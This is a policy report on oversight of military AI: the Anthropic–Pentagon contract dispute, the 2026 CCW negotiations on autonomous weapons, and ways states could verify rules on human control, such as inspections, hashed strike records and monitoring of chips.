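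This is a strong objection to reporting each use of AI, but a weaker one to reporting on systems. Congress could require notice when the military first fields a targeting system, allows it to be used for a new type of target, or finds that it contributed to a wrongful strike. These events are distinct and would be few enough for a committee to examine. Requiring notice would not resolve Patel's other doubt, about whether members and their staff have the expertise to judge what they receive. A joint committee could hire specialists, but that would not make its members keener to scrutinise military AI.

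Deeks also wants "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI. The military would explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions, how it complies with international law and how it trains people to avoid automation bias. Patel replies that such explanations could be boilerplate. Britain's report partly supports her concern, because it is frank about skills but leaves out the figures readers need to judge performance.

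The third remedy is an expert board inside the executive branch, with access to secrets but independent of the agencies it examines. Deeks suggests the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model. Patel considers such oversight critical, but says the existing board would need a wider mission and far more resources to cover military AI. It would also need protection from the president. In January 2025 Trump removed the privacy board's three Democratic members, which left it without enough members to do much of its work.

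Patel also proposes that Congress set minimum staffing for internal oversight offices and have them report directly to its committees. She suggests that agencies stop giving one official the job of both promoting AI and checking it, though she acknowledges that a separate overseer might be easier to ignore. Giving the overseer the power to stop work, as the Navy's SUBSAFE programme does, may reduce that risk.

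### Courts and the press

Most US rules on military AI are internal policies rather than laws that courts can enforce. Trump's June memorandum states, as such orders usually do, that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court. A family bombed because an agency ignored the memorandum therefore could not sue on that ground.

Judges could do more where Congress has given them a role. Deeks expects the court that supervises foreign surveillance to ask about the training data and error rates of AI tools the government relies on. Patel is not sure it would, and suggests that Congress require the government to provide this information. Courts can also force agencies to release records, as when Khan sued the Pentagon for its assessments of civilian casualties. These lawsuits usually take years, so they are more useful for finding patterns than for stopping a faulty system.

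Reporters are faster and do not need a legal right to sue, and most of what the public knows about the Minab inquiry comes from them. Public pressure can also change policy. Patel notes that Deeks's book describes two cases where it led agencies to change their AI plans. But reporters cannot demand documents or test software, and they depend on sources who may have their own reasons to talk. NPR asked the Pentagon when it would carry out the recommendations in the GAO's October report and got no response.

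### Suppliers as a check

Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, which can limit its use through their contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January strategy required contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, and the Pentagon gave it until 27 February 2026 to agree.

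Shortly before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". That label is intended for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, and it restricts what military contractors can do with the company's products. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions coercive and unprecedented. Anthropic sued in two courts in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, so the company remained excluded from Pentagon contracts while the case continued.

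The Pentagon said it did not want to use Claude for mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore more about who should decide how the military may use a product it has bought than about any planned operation.

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that supplying them for that use would be wrong because it could endanger troops and civilians. A developer often knows more than its customers about how its models fail. The company also argued that AI surveillance can combine scattered data, much of it legal to buy, into a detailed picture of a person's life, and that the law has not yet adapted to this. If so, a promise to use the software lawfully would not rule out such surveillance.

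The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no say in a company's terms of service. In the middle of a war, executives might also interpret an unclear term differently from commanders. If each supplier set its own limits, officers would have to remember which model they could use for which task.

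Both arguments have merit. The developer's knowledge is a good reason for the government to listen when a company says its model is unsafe for a particular use, but a weaker reason to let the company decide what kinds of surveillance a democracy should allow. The Pentagon's argument from democracy is strongest when legislators know how the military uses AI and have set clear limits on it. So far, Congress knows little about that use and has set few clear limits.

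A supplier's limits are a fragile check in practice. A company may see little of what users do on a classified network, so it might not learn that they had broken its terms. The military can also change supplier, as it did when Google left Project Maven. Within hours of the February deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract also protected limits similar to Anthropic's. Patel doubts that AI companies in general will restrain national security agencies, because the companies have been urging those agencies to adopt their products.

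Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. They must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed. The policy applies regardless of the outcome of Anthropic's case.

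Part of this policy could make military AI safer by preventing a supplier from installing an update that nobody in the armed forces had tested, or from switching off a system during an operation. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault would also need approval before it could fix the software or turn it off. A contract could deal with this by requiring the supplier to report serious faults at once and the government to respond within a fixed time.

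Congress could also set limits on the two disputed uses itself, so that the limits would not depend on which company won the contract. NOTUS reports that the Senate committee's draft would bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, although Liang finds its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. The draft would not ban fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could still lawfully pursue one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow.

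## International rules and how compliance could be verified

A country that limits its own use of AI in weapons has no guarantee that its rivals will do the same. The law of war already applies to these weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Governments disagree about whether such a treaty is needed. Any treaty would need a way for each party to verify that the others are following the agreed rules.

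### The 2026 review conference

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so in practice any one member can block a decision.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to CCW (2025). The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This would cover a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself, but it apparently wouldn't cover targeting software like Maven. Some delegates complained that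 the draft no longer included agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Traceability would matter for verification because an inspector would need to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of their chair's later remarks to delegates. By then, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, up from 42 a year earlier (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

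The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then got weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, under the draft, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

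Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, Jurist reports. Israel also opposed binding rules, while around 100 countries wanted them (The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The majority, led by Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states, argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

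The experts now have until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", and it does go further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But because the experts must agree by consensus, Russia or the United States can still block whatever they write.

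Løvold concludes that supporters of binding rules will have to pursue them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside it, after CCW members failed to agree on a ban. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could discourage other countries from buying such weapons, but it probably wouldn't bind the countries that build the most advanced ones.

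### Resolutions, summits and declarations

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they are not binding. In resolution 80/57, passed in December 2025, the Assembly called on CCW members to complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted against it, though it had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. In October 2026, 163 states backed another one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is many more than the roughly 100 that wanted binding rules in Geneva a few weeks later, perhaps because voting for a resolution commits a government to very little.

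A separate series of summits deals with military AI in general, including decision-support systems. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

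The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing states promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Unlike the CCW talks, the declaration covers software that recommends targets. It contains no means of checking whether states keep these promises.

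### Pledges about nuclear weapons and the Shenzhen talks

The nuclear-armed states have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. China had resisted such a declaration, and had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months (GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). Russia did not join either statement.

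The Lima pledge is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep it while relying on a warning that software produced and nobody had time to check.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. After returning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

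The first rule covers every military decision, while the second covers only major actions, so it would allow an autonomous drone to attack a single truck if that did not count as major. A written text might have settled which rule the leaders meant, but Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", without mentioning military decisions (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

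### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors have solved difficult verification problems before by measuring something physical. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so, as Fujimoto and Benz explain, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, without opening the missile or learning how its warheads worked.

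A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same camera, motor, processor and warhead, and may differ only by a software update that lets the autonomous one attack without waiting for its operator. An army could show inspectors the restricted version and install the other after they leave. Many remotely piloted drones already need some autonomy to fly or to follow a target after they lose contact, so even an army that obeys a ban on autonomous attacks might have most of the prohibited software on its drones.

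Reading the code would help inspectors check simple programs, such as one that blocks a weapon until it receives an approval signal. It would help much less with a trained model, because inspectors cannot tell from the weights how the model will behave. The weights are also among an army's most sensitive secrets, so a government might refuse access even if it were complying with the rules.

### What an inspector could observe

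Some rules are easier to check than others, and negotiators could choose them partly for that reason.

| What the rule limits | Example | What an inspector could observe | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and types of platforms | No more than 200 large uncrewed combat aircraft | Aircraft at bases and factories, partly from satellites | Build small drones, which fit in a garage |
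| Sites | No armed uncrewed boats within 50 km of a disputed island | Boats entering the zone | Pass off armed boats as survey vessels |
| Procedures | A trained operator must approve every strike | Staffing, control stations, training and exercises | Follow the procedure only when inspectors are present |
| Code | No software that can attack without approval | The version the state chooses to show | Install another version afterwards |
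| Conduct in use | No attack without approval | Wreckage, the pace of attacks, behaviour when radio links fail | Invent the approvals |

Limits on numbers and sites are the easiest to verify, but they do not show whether a person controls each weapon. A ban on certain code addresses human control directly but is the hardest to verify. Rules about procedures and conduct are probably the best compromise, because they concern human control and the actions they govern leave some evidence.

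### Declarations and on-site inspections

The oldest way to verify compliance is for each state to declare what it has and let the others check. A state might list its armed drones by type and base, along with its control stations and trained operators. Inspectors would then visit some of the sites at short notice.

Inspectors would not need to visit every site. Suppose a state has 100 sites and hides a violation at five. If inspectors choose ten sites at random, they have a 42% chance of visiting at least one of the five. If they visit 30 different sites over three years, the chance is 84%. This is enough to deter many governments if inspectors can recognise a violation. They could recognise an undeclared aircraft, but probably not an undeclared software setting.

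Inspectors could learn more by watching the weapons in use. At an exercise, they could ask the host to cut the radio link after a drone has taken off. If the drone then finds and attacks a target nobody had assigned, it can operate autonomously. If it circles or returns home, the test doesn't rule out autonomy, because the host might have installed a restricted version of its software for the exercise.

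Armies could begin this kind of inspection quickly because it needs no new technology. They would have to agree on how hosts could hide unrelated secrets from inspectors, as nuclear and chemical inspections have long allowed.

### Sealed records of strikes

In a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep records of each engagement and seal them with cryptographic codes, so that a treaty organisation could check them later.

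1. When an operator approves a strike, the control station saves what was on the screen, what the operator did and when, and which weapon was used.
2. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the record. Changing a single pixel of the picture would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
3. The state immediately sends the hash to the treaty organisation, which stores it with the time of arrival. The organisation learns nothing about the strike except that there is a record of something.
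4. Months later, inspectors ask for the records of certain strikes. They recalculate the hashes and compare them with the stored ones.

If a state edited a record after a strike went wrong, the hashes would no longer match. The state could also fail to record a strike at all, but the people it attacked would know about the strike and could ask for the record. If 5% of a state's strikes have no valid record, inspectors who check 50 known strikes at random have a 92% chance of finding at least one such strike.

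The first step is the weak point, because a hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since it was sealed. An army could let software approve the strikes and fake the clicks of a human operator. Filming the operator would make this harder, though AI can now generate convincing video. A treaty could require tamper-resistant recorders that both sides have examined, but this would bring back some of the difficulties of inspecting hardware.

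Banks and software companies use hashing every day. No arms control treaty applies it to strikes, so engineers would still need to build and test recorders that work in battle. Delaying inspection by some months would protect operations, but the pictures could still reveal how well a sensor performs. A state might agree to show them only to inspectors from neutral countries, in a room they could not take copies from.

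### Monitoring chips and data centres

Researchers have done more work on verifying rules about developing very large AI models. Training these models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start by letting inspectors into data centres to count the chips and install cameras, so that nobody could secretly move them. Later, the chips might report their own locations. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a signal goes from a server to a chip and back within four milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 600 km away. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could answer from a machine elsewhere.

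Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its work. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs on computers both sides trust and check that the results match. They then work out whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 would be too few for a forbidden training run that needed two million. A state could get round this by spreading the run across many data centres, which is one reason inspectors might have to monitor fairly small ones.

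Another option is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. In one version, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but it would be of little use for training a large model together with other groups.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification that states could combine.

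| Layer | What it could detect | Main way round it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Undeclared work on the chip | A flaw or hidden back door in the chip | Some features are common, but none is secure enough against a determined state |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Differences between declared and actual work | Tampering, or disguised data | Needs development; some versions could be added to existing chips |
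| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | More computing than the state declared | Work designed to look like something else | Needs development and trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | A small, loyal team | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Staff who lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, plans and purchases | Concealment | In use already |

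Baker and colleagues expect that the three technical layers can be circumvented until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they examined need years of research, but they think engineers could design and test one device, a secure processor attached to a chip, in under two years.

None of this would reveal much about drones. Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months, and a small model that recognises vehicles needs far less computing. Training one on eight chips for a week would take an army 1,344 chip-hours, while a run on 5,000 chips for 90 days uses 10.8 million, about 8,000 times as many. A system designed to detect the larger run would miss the smaller one, and lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would mean inspecting universities and video-game studios. Once the model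 is trained, the army can copy it to any number of drones.

Monitoring data centres would be more relevant to the large language models that armed forces use for planning. Two states might agree, for instance, that their military headquarters would use only models that had passed certain tests. Some chips can run code that both sides have approved without revealing either side's secrets to the other, so one state could test another's model without seeing its weights. The testing state would still have to confirm that the tested model was the one in use on a classified network.

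### Insiders and intelligence agencies

Insiders sometimes reveal treaty violations that inspectors cannot find. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its true scale mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

A secret is more likely to come out if many people know it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of revealing it each year, a secret shared by 200 people has an 87% chance of coming out within a year. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands and still stayed largely hidden for over 15 years, so fear and isolation can make the chance per person extremely small. A software update that removes the need for approval might take only a handful of engineers, although the units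 using it would probably notice.

Intelligence agencies can check compliance without the other state's consent. They can intercept messages, watch tests and examine captured weapons, as Ukraine has done with Russian drones. A drone's computer may contain an image-recognition model and the instructions for when to attack. Such software is some of the best evidence available, but agencies usually get it only after the weapon has been used. An agency may also be unable to show other governments how it knows about a violation, which makes it harder to persuade them to respond.

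### Checking that a person approves each strike

Suppose State A and State B agree that a person must approve every strike. To let State A check whether State B is complying, the two could combine several of these methods.

States negotiating a treaty would first need a rule that inspectors can check. "Meaningful human control" is too vague for that, so the treaty might require a trained operator to look at a current picture of each target for at least two minutes before approving an attack. It would have to exempt missile defence, which doesn't allow enough time for such a review.

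State B would then declare its control stations and operators, and inspectors would count them. If B has 120 operators and each approval takes at least two minutes, they can approve at most 3,600 strikes an hour. If A's sensors detected 5,000 separate strikes in one hour, A would know, without seeing B's code, that at least 1,400 of them could not have had the required review.

If the number of strikes is plausible, A could ask for the sealed records of a random sample of them. Inspectors would check that each record existed before anyone asked for it, that the operator was on duty, and that the picture was recent. They could also attend exercises in which B's officers mixed wrong targets with real ones. If operators approved nearly all the wrong targets, B would be meeting the wording of the rule but providing little human control. Interviews with operators and any captured weapons would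 provide evidence beyond what B chose to supply.

These methods would probably reveal whether B's army routinely let software decide. They could easily miss an autonomous mode that B used in only a few special operations. They would also do little to protect A from surprise, because B could comply for years while keeping the unrestricted software ready for the first day of a war. In peacetime there are no strikes to examine, and if A and B went to war, neither would be likely to admit inspectors. The records would be most useful in B's wars against others, or in an inquiry afterwards.

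### What earlier treaties suggest

Nuclear treaties show that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and they exchanged thousands of notifications about their missiles and bombers. But the treaty limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, few enough for inspectors to track, whereas Ukraine alone makes millions of drones a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, so even a good verification system depends on both governments wanting to keep it.

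Chemical weapons are a closer comparison, because many of their ingredients also have civilian uses. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit ordinary factories under rules that protect commercial secrets. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that member states had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, kept part of its arsenal, and the organisation's investigators later blamed its air force for several chemical attacks. They established this from samples, munition fragments and witnesses, and investigators might have to use similar methods after an attack by an autonomous weapon. A laboratory can identify the residues of a chemical weapon, but examining a victim would not show whether software had made the decision to attack.

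Biological weapons may be the closest precedent for verifying rules on military AI. A laboratory can use the same equipment to work on vaccines and weapons, and a small team can do a lot of harm. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. States spent years negotiating one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it expected inspections to expose secrets without catching violators. American officials could raise the same objection to inspecting military AI.

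### Measures that need no verification

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or hotline, that lowers the chance of states misreading each other. Because it does not limit anyone's weapons, a state gains less by breaking it than by breaking an arms control agreement. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, but that these measures could begin now.

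Several Cold War agreements offer models. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1972 their navies agreed on rules to prevent collisions and mock attacks at sea, and officers from both sides met privately every year to discuss incidents. Navies with autonomous boats could hold similar meetings to discuss incidents in which one came too close to another vessel.

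The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The channel will be useful only if the two governments respond to each other. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon.

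The other side must also believe the message. A government that blamed a software fault for its boat's attack would be more convincing if it also withdrew every other boat running the same software, because the other navy could see the withdrawal and the government would lose the use of those boats.

Notifying rivals of tests is simpler. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. A similar notice for a large exercise with autonomous weapons could give the dates and area without describing the software. This would make unusual drone movements less alarming, although a government planning an attack could announce an exercise as cover.

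States can also share safety methods. In 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon lawyer, publicly described the coded locks that the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Armed forces could likewise publish their methods for testing targeting systems or recording near misses, because a rival that copied them would be less likely to start a war by mistake.

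### Are unverifiable rules worthless?

Sceptics argue that a rule nobody can verify restrains only the states honest enough to follow it. The Soviet biological weapons programme is good evidence for this view. Such a rule may also restrain countries unevenly, since a free press is more likely to expose a violation in the United States than in China or Russia.

Whether the argument is right depends on how much a state loses if its rival cheats. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth *b* to State A, compared with having no rule, and that A loses *c* if it keeps the rule and B secretly does not. If the chance of B cheating is *q*, A does better with the rule when (1 − *q*) × *b* is greater than *q* × *c*, or in other words when

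*q* < *b* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

For a ban on autonomous drone swarms, *c* could be large, because a country without them might lose a battle to one that had hidden some. If *c* is four times *b*, A should accept the ban only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 20%. Without good verification, few governments would put the chance that low for a serious rival.

*c* may be close to zero for a ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons. If B secretly put a machine in charge of its missiles, A would not become safer by doing the same, because it would then have to fear both machines. A should therefore keep the rule whatever B does. Strategists who think automatic retaliation deters attacks would put *c* higher, but the United States and China were apparently willing to make their 2024 pledge without any means of checking it.

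A treaty can discourage the use of a weapon even without inspections, because military lawyers can refuse to approve a banned weapon and companies may not want to build it. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had widely fielded them. The protocol has no inspection system, yet no army is known to have used such lasers on a large scale since. This may have been an easy case, because blinding lasers offered only a modest military advantage, whereas autonomous drones are already useful in Ukraine. Some governments have also abandoned unverified bans when they felt threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines because of the danger from Russia.

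A treaty can reduce *c* by making it easier for a state to respond when a rival cheats. New START let either party withdraw with three months' notice, which was reasonable for missiles because they take years to build. Under the same rule, a state that could install new software overnight would gain a long head start. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore have to let its members keep developing defences against these weapons and suspend their own obligations within days.
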